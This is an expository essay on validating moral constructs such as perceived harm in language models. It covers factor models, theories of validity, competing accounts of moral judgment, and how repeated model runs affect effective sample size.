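# Validating Latent Moral Constructs in Language Models: Harm, Mediation, Factor Structure and Measurement Invariance

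## What is a latent moral construct, and what changes when a language model answers?

A latent construct is a property that researchers can't observe directly, so they infer it from several answers that they assume it causes. Intelligence and extraversion are examples. Those in moral psychology include perceived harm (a respondent's judgment that an act makes someone suffer or damages them) and concern for purity. Psychologists give people questionnaires or vignettes (short descriptions of acts to judge) and look at which ratings rise and fall together. In the past few years, researchers have given the same materials to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have often interpreted the answers as they would a person's.

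In a hypothetical study, 200 people read a vignette in which a night nurse reads a sleeping patient's diary, puts it back and never tells anyone. They rate, from 1 to 7, how wrong this was and how harmful. A researcher then asks one language model the same two questions in 200 separate conversations, called runs. Each set of ratings forms a table with 200 rows and two columns, and a statistics program can compute averages and correlations from either.

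Suppose wrongness and harm correlate at 0.5 in both. Among the people, those who saw more harm in the nurse's act also tended to condemn it more, but the correlation doesn't show why. Seeing harm may lead people to condemn, condemning may lead them to report harm, or some people may tend to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says (a response bias). Whatever the reason, the people differ from one another in ways that can be explained.

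The model's 200 rows all come from one network reading the same prompt, so they differ only in the random draw. A correlation of 0.5 here means that after writing "6" for wrongness, the model is more likely to write a high number for harm. If the researcher asks the two questions in separate conversations, nothing connects row 17 of one column with row 17 of the other, so the correlation disappears apart from chance, even if the model's verdicts depend closely on harm.

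### The one-factor model

The simplest formal statement of what a latent construct does is the one-factor model:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a respondent's answer to one item, and η (eta) is the respondent's level of the construct, which researchers usually scale to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer from someone whose η is 0. The factor loading λ (lambda) is how much the expected answer changes when η goes up by one unit. The error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the answer, from a quirk of the item's wording to a slip of the finger. Each item has its own τ, λ and ε, while all the items share η. If an item about the patient's suffering has τ = 4 and λ = 0.8, a person one standard deviation above average in perceived harm should answer around 4.8, and a person one standard deviation below average should answer around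 3.2.

Nobody can check this equation on a single item, since η is unobserved. What makes it testable, as Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, explain, is what it implies for several items at once. If η is all that the items have in common, then among respondents with the same η the answers to different items are unrelated. It follows that the covariance of two items is the product of their loadings and the variance of η:

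cov(x₁, x₂) = λ₁λ₂ Var(η)

With four items, the data can contradict the model. The model implies that cov(x₁, x₂) · cov(x₃, x₄) equals cov(x₁, x₃) · cov(x₂, x₄), because both equal λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄ Var(η)². If the two products differ by more than chance allows, one construct does not account for the answers. A single harm rating of one nurse therefore does not test for a latent construct in this sense. A researcher would need at least four differently worded items.

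When a model answers, the term to check is Var(η), the variance of the construct across respondents. If every respondent has the same η, this variance is zero, and so is every covariance in the table, whatever the loadings are.

Even a good fit does not show that the construct exists. Borsboom and colleagues cite a 1978 demonstration in which Wood had people toss coins and scored the tosses as test answers. The results perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard latent variable model for right-or-wrong items. They also point out that a model with five continuous factors and a model with six types of person can imply the same averages and covariances, so on this evidence the "Big Five" personality traits could equally be six personality types.

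### Moral Foundations Theory and its questionnaires

Many studies of language models use questionnaires based on Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists the theory's four claims: some moral foundations are innate, culture shapes them, moral judgments are often quick and automatic, and morality has several principles that can conflict. The original foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (or sanctity). The older questionnaire, the MFQ-30 (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008, *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*), has six scored items per foundation, each answered from 0 to 5, so each foundation's score runs from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care and 12.6 on purity. In one half of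 the questionnaire, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral thinking, such as "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" (a care item quoted in *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self*). In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things "even if no one is harmed".

The MFQ-30 has had problems with its factor structure, meaning how many constructs underlie the answers and which items belong to each construct. *Remapping the foundations of morality* tested the existing factor models on people's answers and confirmed that they fit poorly. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) wrote a replacement, the MFQ-2, and finalised it on 3,902 people in 19 countries. It has 36 items and six foundations, because they split fairness into equality (equal shares) and proportionality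 (shares according to merit). Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5. The six care items have loadings (λ) between 0.64 and 0.74 on the care factor, which are typical values for a scale that works well.

A care score records how much weight someone claims to give to suffering in general. It differs from perceived harm, since two people with the same score can disagree about whether the nurse harmed anyone. How care scores relate to perceived harm depends on one's theory of harm.

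### Two accounts of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct it is named after. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) popularized the term in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, which describes a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In their account, a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that relate it to other constructs and, at some point in the network, to things we can observe. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking whether they come true.

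Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, others could reply that it might instead measure academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the test also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes ambition seem an unlikely explanation. They also want researchers to check whether scores reflect habits of answering, and cite a test of data interpretation on which scores depended heavily on a preference for "probably true" over "certainly true", regardless of content.

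In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They therefore think researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores, and worry less about how it relates to other attributes.

The difference matters in practice if, for example, every harmful act in a set of vignettes comes with words like "cried" or "bled", and a respondent reacts only to those words. The harm ratings will correlate with everything that harm correlates with. A researcher who follows Cronbach and Meehl will discover the problem if someone thinks to write a vignette that has the words without the harm, or the harm without the words. On the causal account, the ratings were never a valid measure of perceived harm, however well they correlated. But the causal account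 requires something very hard to establish. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) apply it to language models in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, and concede that data alone cannot prove that a latent trait exists. The case has to rest on substantive theory, and they found no such theory for models.

Both accounts need work before they can apply to a language model. Much of the human network has no counterpart in a model. For example, people's purity scores on the MFQ-30 correlate with church attendance and sensitivity to disgust, but a model doesn't attend church. Researchers would have to build a new network that predicts what a model's harm ratings should correlate with. The causal account requires something in the model that varies and changes the ratings. That may be easier to look for in a model than in a brain, since researchers can inspect and alter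 the model's internals.

Human measurement is not a secure standard for models either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### How a model produces a rating

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, write this as a conditional probability, which in words is

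P(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. For the nurse vignette the outcome might be a probability of 0.30 for "5", 0.60 for "6" and 0.10 for "7". The software then has to choose. Under greedy decoding it takes the most probable token every time, so all 200 runs read "6". Otherwise it draws at random, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. At temperature T the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

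| Temperature | "5" | "6" | "7" | Standard deviation of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

The spread among 200 people is a fact about those people. The spread among 200 runs depends partly on a number that the researcher typed in. Where a developer exposes the token probabilities, the researcher can even skip the runs and read the distribution directly, since the runs only estimate it. (Many recent models write out some reasoning before they answer. The reasoning then differs from run to run, and the ratings vary with it.)

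Peereboom and colleagues gave two personality questionnaires to 365 people and collected about 400 runs from each of three OpenAI models, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that newer systems have long since replaced. They drew the temperature at random between 0 and 1 so that the models' answers would vary. One of the GPT-4 versions still gave the same answer to some items in every run, so they had to leave it out of the factor analysis.

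A model retains nothing from one run to the next unless someone puts the earlier text into the prompt. Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) relied on this in *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, when they gave the MFQ-30 to versions of GPT-3 and to Google's PaLM. They asked each question 50 times and repeated the instructions each time, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

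Suppose John has a 0.70 probability of getting a test item right. Borsboom and colleagues, in the 2003 paper, distinguish two things this could mean. Either John would succeed on 70% of attempts, or 70% of the people at John's level always succeed and the rest always fail. Data from many people who each answer once cannot distinguish these readings. To find out, one would have to ask John the same item repeatedly and brainwash him in between, as psychometricians have long imagined. Asking a language model the same item in a fresh context each time comes close to this.

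So 200 runs describe John thoroughly. The one-factor model, as psychologists normally use it, describes how John differs from other people. Borsboom and colleagues argue that it gives no information about what goes on inside him, because his η is a constant and a constant cannot cause anything. Peereboom and colleagues treat each language model as a population to sample from, but they grant that it may be more like one average individual. In that case validation fails, because nobody can validate an instrument on a single individual. It is also unclear how many independent respondents the runs amount to. A researcher can instead find variation by using many acts, prompts or language models, but this changes what η means. Across acts, for instance, η describes how harmful the model rates each act rather than how respondents differ.

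Post-training is another complication. Pre-training teaches the network to predict the next token in a body of text, and post-training then adapts it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. A rating of the nurse may therefore reflect a developer's choices as much as the original text. Abdulhai and colleagues found that DaVinci3, a version of GPT-3 they believed had been trained on human feedback, was further from human groups in its moral foundation scores than its predecessor, DaVinci2. Two old models are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that answers can shift between versions of one product.

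### Stand-in or subject

Researchers collect such ratings for two purposes. Some use the model as a stand-in for people, to predict cheaply how a human sample would rate a new vignette. Others want to learn about the model itself, and Ye and colleagues review only studies of this second kind.

When a model stands in for human raters, the right test is the kind that Cronbach and Meehl call criterion-oriented. They remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, only whether the score on the block test predicts something useful. Likewise, a model is an adequate stand-in if its average ratings on unseen vignettes match those of the human population the researcher cares about, and it hardly matters why they match.

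When the model is the subject of study, the same match between its ratings and people's has several possible explanations. Suppose people rate the nurse's act 5.8 for wrongness and 3.1 for harm on average, and the model gives the same ratings. It may have an internal estimate of the patient's suffering that affects its verdict. Or it may have learned from its training text which acts people condemn, and produce the harm rating separately. The vignette and its published ratings may have been in the training data, or post-training may have rewarded such answers. Changing the vignette may not show which explanation is right. If the patient wakes up and weeps, a model whose verdict depends on its estimate of suffering should raise both ratings, but so should a model that only predicts people's ratings well, because people would raise theirs. The more accurately a model predicts people's ratings,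 the harder it is to distinguish these explanations from ratings alone.

Ye and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by defining a construct in a model as a "synthetic behavioral manifestation", meaning a systematic pattern in its answers. They make no claim about an underlying psychological state. This definition is reasonable for describing or controlling what a model writes, but it does not support the claim that a model condemns acts because they seem harmful, since a pattern in the answers cannot also cause those answers.

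Disagreement with people is not conclusive either. A model that rates every act two points more harmful than people do would be a poor substitute for human raters, but its ratings might still track harm with perfect consistency. In the equation, τ would differ between the model and people, but λ would be the same.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared language models with various human groups. They took each model's majority answer to each MFQ-30 question, computed five foundation scores, and added up the absolute differences between these and each group's average scores. PaLM came closest to a human group. But this method leaves only one row of 30 numbers for each model, which is not enough to estimate a loading or find out whether the six care items belong together.

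## What does it mean to say that moral judgment depends on perceived harm?

The psychologist Kurt Gray and several colleagues developed the theory of dyadic morality, which makes perceived harm the basis of moral judgment. The theory defines harm more narrowly than everyday speech does. It requires an agent who acts on purpose, a vulnerable patient (the one acted upon), and a causal link through which the agent damages the patient. The agent and the patient are the "dyad". A landslide that buries a village isn't the kind of harm that leads to condemnation, because nobody intended it.

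According to the theory, people compare an act with this template, much as they might judge how birdlike an animal is. The closer the match, the more wrong the act seems. *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment* (Gray, MacCormack and colleagues, 2022) uses this to explain why child abuse seems worse than an accident (less intention), a failed attempt (less damage) or graffiti on concrete (a less vulnerable victim).

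Perceived harm also depends on what the observer believes. Gray and colleagues cite an anthropological example in which Brahmin Indians condemn a son for eating chicken after his father's funeral. Outsiders see no victim, but the Brahmins believe that eating meat interrupts the cleansing of the father's "death pollution" and dooms the father to eternal suffering. A researcher who writes a vignette therefore controls the facts in it, but not how much harm respondents see.

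In the theory, moral judgment also affects perceived harm. Gray and colleagues point out that a person who hears that an act is extremely immoral will infer that it is harmful. Each judgment can then strengthen the other, a process that proponents call the dyadic loop and use to explain why moral disputes polarise. In Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, by contrast, a gut feeling produces the moral judgment, and people bring up harm afterwards to justify it.

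Both theories allow harm and wrongness ratings to correlate, and the size of the correlation doesn't help to choose between them. Suppose that

wrongness = a · harm + u

harm = b · wrongness + v

where u and v are all the other influences, unrelated to each other and with equal variance. Solving the two equations gives a correlation of

(a + b) / √((1 + a²)(1 + b²))

which stays the same if a and b trade places. A correlation of 0.45 could mean that harm affects wrongness (a = 0.5, b = 0), that wrongness affects harm (a = 0, b = 0.5), or that each affects the other about half as strongly (a = b = 0.24).

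### The theory as formulas

Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, puts the theory into equations so that AI systems can compute with it, without testing whether it is true. A is how intentional the agent seems, P is how vulnerable the patient seems, and H is how strongly the act seems to cause harm. The suffering that people observe, S, depends on P and H, and wrongness, W, depends on A and S:

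S = f(P, H, U₁)

W = g(A, S, U₂)

The U terms stand for influences outside the model. For actual calculations, Varshney proposes

W = k(A × P × H)^α

The weight k depends on the kind of act and is above 1 for some acts, such as those that break a sacred taboo. The exponent α describes how steeply outrage grows and may differ between cultures. The formula multiplies its terms, so W is zero whenever any of them is zero. For example, smashing a rock isn't wrong because a rock has a P of zero.

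Varshney gives no numerical example, but we can construct one from the case of the nurse who reads a sleeping patient's diary. Suppose the vignette leaves open whether the nurse mistook the diary for a medical chart, so an observer puts A at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The patient is ill and asleep (P = 0.8) and will never find out (H = 0.1). With k and α both set to 1, W = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04.

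Now suppose the patient wakes up, sees the nurse reading and weeps. H rises to 0.6 and W to 0.24. Varshney then adds a step for the Knobe effect, which is people's tendency to read intention back from bad outcomes. In the standard example, a chief executive cares only about profit and starts a programme that affects the environment. People say that the executive harmed the environment intentionally, but if the same indifference happens to help the environment, they don't call the help intentional. Varshney writes the inference as Bayes' rule:

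Pr(A | S, H) ∝ Pr(S | A, H) · Pr(A)

If the observer thinks tears are three times as likely after deliberate snooping as after an honest mistake, even odds of snooping become three to one. A rises to 0.75 and W rises to 0.36, nine times its original value. With α = 0.5, W would only triple, from 0.2 to 0.6.

This step fits badly with the equation for S, in which suffering does not depend on intention. Once the observer has settled on H and P, they should learn nothing more about A from the tears. Varshney therefore adds an arrow from S to A, and acknowledges that the resulting diagram is no longer causal.

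Varshney describes two more operations. In typecasting, A and P trade off within one person, so observers who see the nurse as a victim of exhaustion also see the nurse as less of an agent. In completion, people fill in a missing half of the dyad. Someone who sees no specific victim of the nurse's act may think of patients in general, who can no longer trust the night staff. However, the equations include no effect of W on H, so they leave out the half of the dyadic loop in which condemnation raises perceived harm.

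Taking logarithms shows how researchers might test the formula:

log W = log k + α log A + α log P + α log H

The three slopes have to be equal, which data could disprove. But the test needs ratings with a true zero, which a scale from 1 to 7 lacks. Researchers would also have to fix k in advance, because the formula fits any set of average ratings if every vignette can have its own k.

### Offensive acts without a victim

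Much of the human evidence concerns acts that offend people without obviously hurting anyone. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, presented stories about such acts, including one about cleaning a toilet with a flag, to 360 adults and children. The participants came from two social classes in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Porto Alegre and Recife. The study tested who would moralise the acts, meaning who would say that an act should be stopped or punished and that it is wrong even where local custom allows it. If morality is only about harm, people who see an act as harmless should not moralise it.

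Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, moralised them. Among these participants, emotional reactions, such as being bothered by the act, predicted condemnation better than judgments of harm did.

Defenders of the dyadic theory reply that the acts were harmless only in the researchers' view. When the researchers asked adults about consensual incest, for example, 59% named a victim. Haidt and colleagues knew of a similar objection to earlier research in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar, where people think it immoral for a widow to eat fish. The rule seems arbitrary to Americans, but people in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a widow's sexual appetite, which leads her to offend her dead husband's spirit.

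The objection works against any argument that starts from the researcher's own view of what is harmless. It is weaker against the comparison of predictors, because Haidt and colleagues used the participants' own judgments of harm in that comparison. Still, the better predictor need not be the cause, and people may report a feeling more reliably than a harm they find hard to put into words.

### Disgust and harm in the same equation

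Schein, Ritter and Gray (2016), in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, examined whether disgusting acts seem wrong because they seem harmful. In their broadest study, 169 Americans rated 24 acts, including finding a hair in one's food and having sex for money. After they removed the eight plainly harmful acts, such as theft, a one-point rise in disgust went with a 0.51-point rise in immorality. They attributed 0.27 of this to perceived harm and 0.18 to how weird the act seemed, which left 0.05 for disgust itself.

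In another study by Schein and colleagues, 145 people each read one of ten religious or anti-religious statements, such as "God does not exist". Disgust had a total effect of 0.72 on condemnation, of which 0.52 went through perceived harm. But when they replaced harm with anger as the mediator, the indirect effect was 0.45. Because the analysis found an indirect effect through either mediator, it is weak evidence for both.

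Their study of same-sex marriage, with 169 participants, has a more basic problem. Perceived harm appeared to account for 0.23 of a total effect of 0.32, but they measured it with a scale of belief in a dangerous world. One item reads "any day now, chaos and anarchy could erupt around us". A person can believe this without thinking that same-sex marriage hurts anybody.

Schein and colleagues concede that mediation analysis is not strict causal evidence. They also ran reversed models, in which disgust mediated the effect of harm, and found effects close to zero. These models do not test whether people first condemn an act and then see harm in it, although Schein and colleagues themselves theorize that this happens.

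Gray and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 43 young adults took propranolol, a beta blocker that dampens bodily arousal, and 47 others took a placebo. About two hours later, the participants rated how immoral, harmful and gross various acts were. Some were everyday wrongs, such as deceiving a friend, and others were unusual "purity" violations, such as having sex with a corpse. The table gives the change in immorality ratings, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in harm or disgust ratings, holding the other fixed.

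| Group and type of act | Perceived harm | Disgust |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo, everyday | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Placebo, purity | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Propranolol, everyday | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Propranolol, purity | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The drug did not make the acts seem less immoral overall, but it weakened the link between disgust and condemnation for purity violations. That result only just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.048), and the analysis included only three purity violations. Gray and colleagues conclude, in what they call the affective harm account, that harm matters for every kind of act, while feelings matter most when an act is unusual and its harm unclear.

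Among participants given a placebo, disgust predicted condemnation of purity violations about three times as strongly as harm did, which is similar to what Haidt and colleagues found in 1993. The drug trial also can't establish that harm causes condemnation, because Gray and colleagues randomised arousal but not perceived harm. They measured harm by asking how harmful the act was and whether it had a victim. The answers correlated at only about 0.3, which is low for two questions about the same thing.

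### Suffering or injustice?

People approve of some acts that intentionally cause suffering, such as imprisoning violent criminals, fighting in self-defence in war and running painful animal tests for a vaccine. Intentionally causing suffering is therefore not enough to make people judge an act wrong. Piazza, Sousa and colleagues (2018), in *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?*, argue that people must also see the act as unjust. They further object that words like "harmful" and "cruel" often imply that an act was wrong, so a correlation between "harmful" and "wrong" is partly due to the words' overlapping meanings.

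They therefore measured harm by asking whether an act caused someone pain or reduced their wellbeing. They combined answers to separate questions about whether it was unjust, unfair, selfish or dishonest into an injustice score. First they had 155 Americans each recall a real wrong. Across the 138 usable answers, injustice predicted wrongness with a standardised coefficient of 0.48, against 0.29 for harm. Then three samples, of 206 Americans, 251 Americans and 414 Greek students, judged ten invented acts. In a combined analysis of each sample, a one-point rise in injustice went with 0.47, 0.45 and 0.54 more points of wrongness, respectively, compared with 0.16, 0.13 and 0.10 for harm.

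The coefficients differed greatly between acts, which the averages don't show. When the first American sample judged a woman who kicks a dog in the head, the coefficient was 0.55 for harm and 0.15 for injustice. When they judged consensual incest, it was 0.66 for impurity, and the coefficients for harm and injustice were both below 0.1.

The complaint about vocabulary also applies to Piazza and colleagues, since "unjust" is at least as close in meaning to "wrong" as "harmful" is. At a reviewer's request they ran analyses without "unjust", but "unfair" and "selfish" raise the same concern. They also report that a factor analysis did not cleanly separate their ten questions, so respondents may not have distinguished injustice, harm and impurity.

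Royzman and Borislow (2022) are sceptical of every such theory because they concluded that moral judgments are too capricious and context-dependent to fit any single template. In their scenarios, as described in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing* (Kürthy and Sousa, 2024), a boxer hits an opponent to win a competition, or a student leaves her boyfriend to have more time for her work. Participants agreed that these people put their own interests first, but denied that they had done wrong. The boxer is also a difficult case for Varshney's formula. A legal knockout punch is intentional, does damage and lands on someone who can feel pain, so W can stay low only if k is very small.

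Kürthy and Sousa reply that Royzman and Borislow never asked participants about injustice. When they asked 301 people about it, using six of the same scenarios, answers about injustice and wrongness correlated between 0.42 and 0.85. They then wrote fair and unfair versions of four scenarios and gave each of 888 people one version to read. In the unfair versions, the boxer wins with an illegal punch, and Jen leaves Greg without an explanation although he has always been considerate. More people called the act wrong in the unfair version of every scenario. The correlation between version and verdict was 0.84 for the boxer, but only 0.29 for an employer who doesn't renew two contracts.

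This is better evidence than correlations between ratings, because Kürthy and Sousa changed the scenarios themselves. But they checked only whether the protagonist foresaw the harm, not how much harm people saw, and Greg probably suffers more if Jen gives no reason. Gray and colleagues think critics of their theory should collect graded ratings of harm and immorality, and include acts both more and less harmful than the supposed exception, which Kürthy and Sousa didn't do. Kürthy and Sousa raise a different limitation, that "unjust harm" may be the typical meaning of "morally wrong" when people apply the phrase to actions.

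Moral pluralists hold that people condemn acts for reasons beyond harm and injustice. The anthropologist Richard Shweder distinguishes three moral codes: autonomy (harm, rights and justice), community (duty and respect for one's role) and divinity (purity and sanctity). The results of Piazza and colleagues support some form of pluralism, because impurity predicted wrongness in all three samples that judged the invented acts, even after controlling for harm and injustice. In Greece, disrespect for authority also predicted wrongness, more strongly than harm did.

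Gray and colleagues accept that loyalty, fairness and purity are different values, but argue that people judge violations of all of them by perceived harm. A breach of purity, for example, seems wrong to the extent that it seems to damage something, perhaps a soul or a family. Schein and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings of harm and impurity correlated at 0.87, and doubt that the two are distinct. When measures overlap that much, regression can't reliably separate their effects on moral judgment, and the result may depend on how researchers word the questions.

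### Several hypotheses under one name

These researchers define harm in different ways. Haidt and colleagues at one point define it broadly enough to include injustice and violations of rights. Piazza and colleagues restrict it to pain and lost wellbeing, and in dyadic morality, harm requires an intentional agent. Respondents who are asked "How harmful was this?" on a questionnaire have to supply their own definition.

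"Judgment depends on harm" is just as ambiguous about the dependence. It can name at least seven hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | What it implies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Acts with higher harm ratings also get higher wrongness ratings | The two ratings are unrelated across acts |
| Sensitivity to described damage | The nurse's act gets a worse rating if the patient weeps | Adding or removing the tears changes nothing |
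| Causal role of perceived harm | Seeing more harm in the same act makes it seem more wrong | Perceived harm changes and the verdict doesn't |
| Only route | Disgust or impurity affects the verdict only by changing perceived harm | They still affect it when perceived harm stays fixed |
| Necessity | Nobody condemns the nurse without seeing a victim | People condemn the act and see no harm at all |
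| Injustice condition | Suffering makes an act wrong only if the agent inflicts it unjustly | Suffering that people consider just still makes the act seem wrong |
| Feedback | Learning that an act is wrong raises its harm rating | The harm rating stays where it was |

Dyadic morality holds that perceived harm predicts and helps cause moral judgment, and that moral judgment in turn affects perceived harm. Its proponents allow rare cases in which people judge an act wrong without perceiving harm. The affective harm account drops the hypothesis that perceived harm is the only route to moral judgment, because it allows disgust an independent influence. Kürthy and Sousa defend the injustice condition but allow for moral concerns unrelated to injustice.

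A study of a language model has to choose which of these hypotheses to test, because evidence for one may provide little support for another. For instance, a model that only predicts people's ratings well would satisfy both the prediction and the sensitivity hypotheses. The causal-role hypothesis, that a model condemns acts because they seem harmful, requires evidence that changing the model's own estimate of harm changes its verdict.

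The study also has to choose a definition of harm and vignettes that distinguish it from the other definitions. For example, if the nurse stumbles in the dark and breaks the patient's wrist, the patient is in great pain but the nurse didn't intend it. Moral judgment of the nurse should then be severe if it depends on suffering, but mild if it depends on dyadic harm.

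## How many independent respondents does a language model provide?

Statistics software will treat 200 runs of one vignette as 200 respondents unless the researcher specifies otherwise. But the runs are more like 200 tosses of one bent coin. They estimate how often that coin lands heads to within about seven percentage points, but provide almost no information about other coins.

In one sense the runs are independent, once the prompt, the settings and the network's parameters θ are fixed:

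P(x₁, x₂ | prompt, θ) = P(x₁ | prompt, θ) · P(x₂ | prompt, θ)

In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) accepts that such runs may be "conditionally independent draws" from one model's output distribution, given a fixed θ, but points out that they lack the independence of answers from different people. Suppose a researcher wants to know about language models in general, picks one at random and runs it twice. Unlike answers from two randomly chosen people, the model's two answers are connected because they come from the same network. If the first is 7, the second will probably be high too.

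Repeated runs therefore support conclusions about one model's answers to one prompt, such as how often it rates the diary-reading nurse 6 for wrongness or whether an update changed its average rating. They don't show how the model would judge other acts or how other models would judge the nurse.

Averaging more runs doesn't remove a model's errors either. When many people guess a quantity, their average is often close to the truth because their separate errors partly cancel. This is called the wisdom of crowds. Lin cites an experiment by Aher, Arriaga and Kalai in which simulated participants did not show this effect, because they answered as if from a single body of knowledge.

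Even this limited independence can fail. If a model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, its early answers become part of the prompt for later ones, so the conversation is the smallest independent unit. Companies also sometimes update a model without announcing it, and runs from before and after such an update come from different networks.

### Fifty or a hundred questionnaires from one model

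Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2, the newer moral foundations questionnaire, to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language. One analysis compared four languages that Aksoy classes as Western (English, French, Spanish and Russian) with Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. GPT-4o-mini's average care score was 4.64 (SD 0.32) in the Western languages and 4.27 (SD 0.42) in the others. The t-statistic (the difference divided by its standard error) was 13.9.

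That figure comes from counting 400 questionnaires on each side. It means that another 400 runs in the same languages would give nearly the same difference. But Aksoy asked about Western and non-Western languages, and there were only four of each. In the extreme case, all runs in a language would give the same score, and all the variation would be between languages. A t-test comparing the four Western averages with the four non-Western ones would then give a t of about 1.2, well short of the 2.4 usually needed for significance.

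Aksoy also used analysis of variance (ANOVA) to test whether the models differed from one another. The F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, was 3,264 for care. When real differences exist, F grows roughly in proportion to the number of runs. With the same models and differences, ten runs per language would have given an F of about 330, and a thousand would have given more than 30,000.

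Aksoy then compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages. This comparison can show that a model's average differs from the human average, but not that the model is unusual, because a single person who answered 100 times would probably also show a statistically significant difference from that average.

In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) gave the MFQ-2 to six models using short personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. Each persona named one of 19 cultural contexts, and each model answered 50 times per persona. Münker calls the results "synthetic populations". However, each model's 50 answers for Japan are repeated responses to the same instruction, so an interval around their average describes how precisely Münker measured that model's response to the instruction. It doesn't describe variation among Japanese people, or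 even among the Japanese characters that the model could play.

Münker ran an ANOVA on each item to test whether a model distinguished between cultures. For Mistral 7B, 34 of the 36 items showed no significant difference, compared with two for Qwen 2.5 7B. These counts depend on how much a model's answers vary between runs as well as how much they differ between cultures. A model with tiny differences between cultures would show a significant difference on every item if those differences were the same in every run. For Llama 3.3 70B, some of the tests gave no result because the answers varied too little.

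### The design effect

A standard formula from survey sampling shows how much information repeated runs add. Suppose a researcher has k vignettes and runs each one m times. The answer on run j of vignette i is

xᵢⱼ = μ + vᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall average, vᵢ is how far vignette i lies from that average, and eᵢⱼ is the random variation between runs. The total variance σ² is the variance between vignettes, σᵥ², plus the variance between runs, σₑ². The intraclass correlation ρ (rho) is the share of the total variance that lies between vignettes, σᵥ²/σ². It is also the correlation between two runs of the same vignette.

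The average of all the answers contains k independent values of v and km independent values of e, so its variance is

Var(average) = σᵥ²/k + σₑ²/(km)

Replacing σᵥ² with ρσ² and σₑ² with (1 − ρ)σ² gives

Var(average) = (σ²/km) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that km independent answers would have. The factor in square brackets, the design effect, measures how much clustering inflates that variance. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would carry as much information.

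With 20 vignettes, 100 runs each and ρ = 0.95, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.95 = 95.05. The 2,000 answers therefore carry as much information as about 21 independent ones (2,000/95.05).

| Vignettes | Runs of each | Answers | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 20.9 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 21.0 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 21.1 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 105.0 |

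Adding runs can't raise the effective sample size above k/ρ, where k is the number of vignettes and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same vignette. With 20 vignettes and ρ = 0.95, that limit is 21.05. Collecting 2,000 answers across 100 vignettes instead of 20 makes the effective sample size about five times larger.

The right margin of error depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. If the researcher only wants this model's average rating of these 20 vignettes, the differences between vignettes aren't a source of error, and the 95% interval is about ±0.015. If the vignettes stand for a wider class of acts, the interval is about ±0.7. Treating the answers as 2,000 independent respondents gives ±0.07, which is too wide for the first purpose and too narrow for the second.

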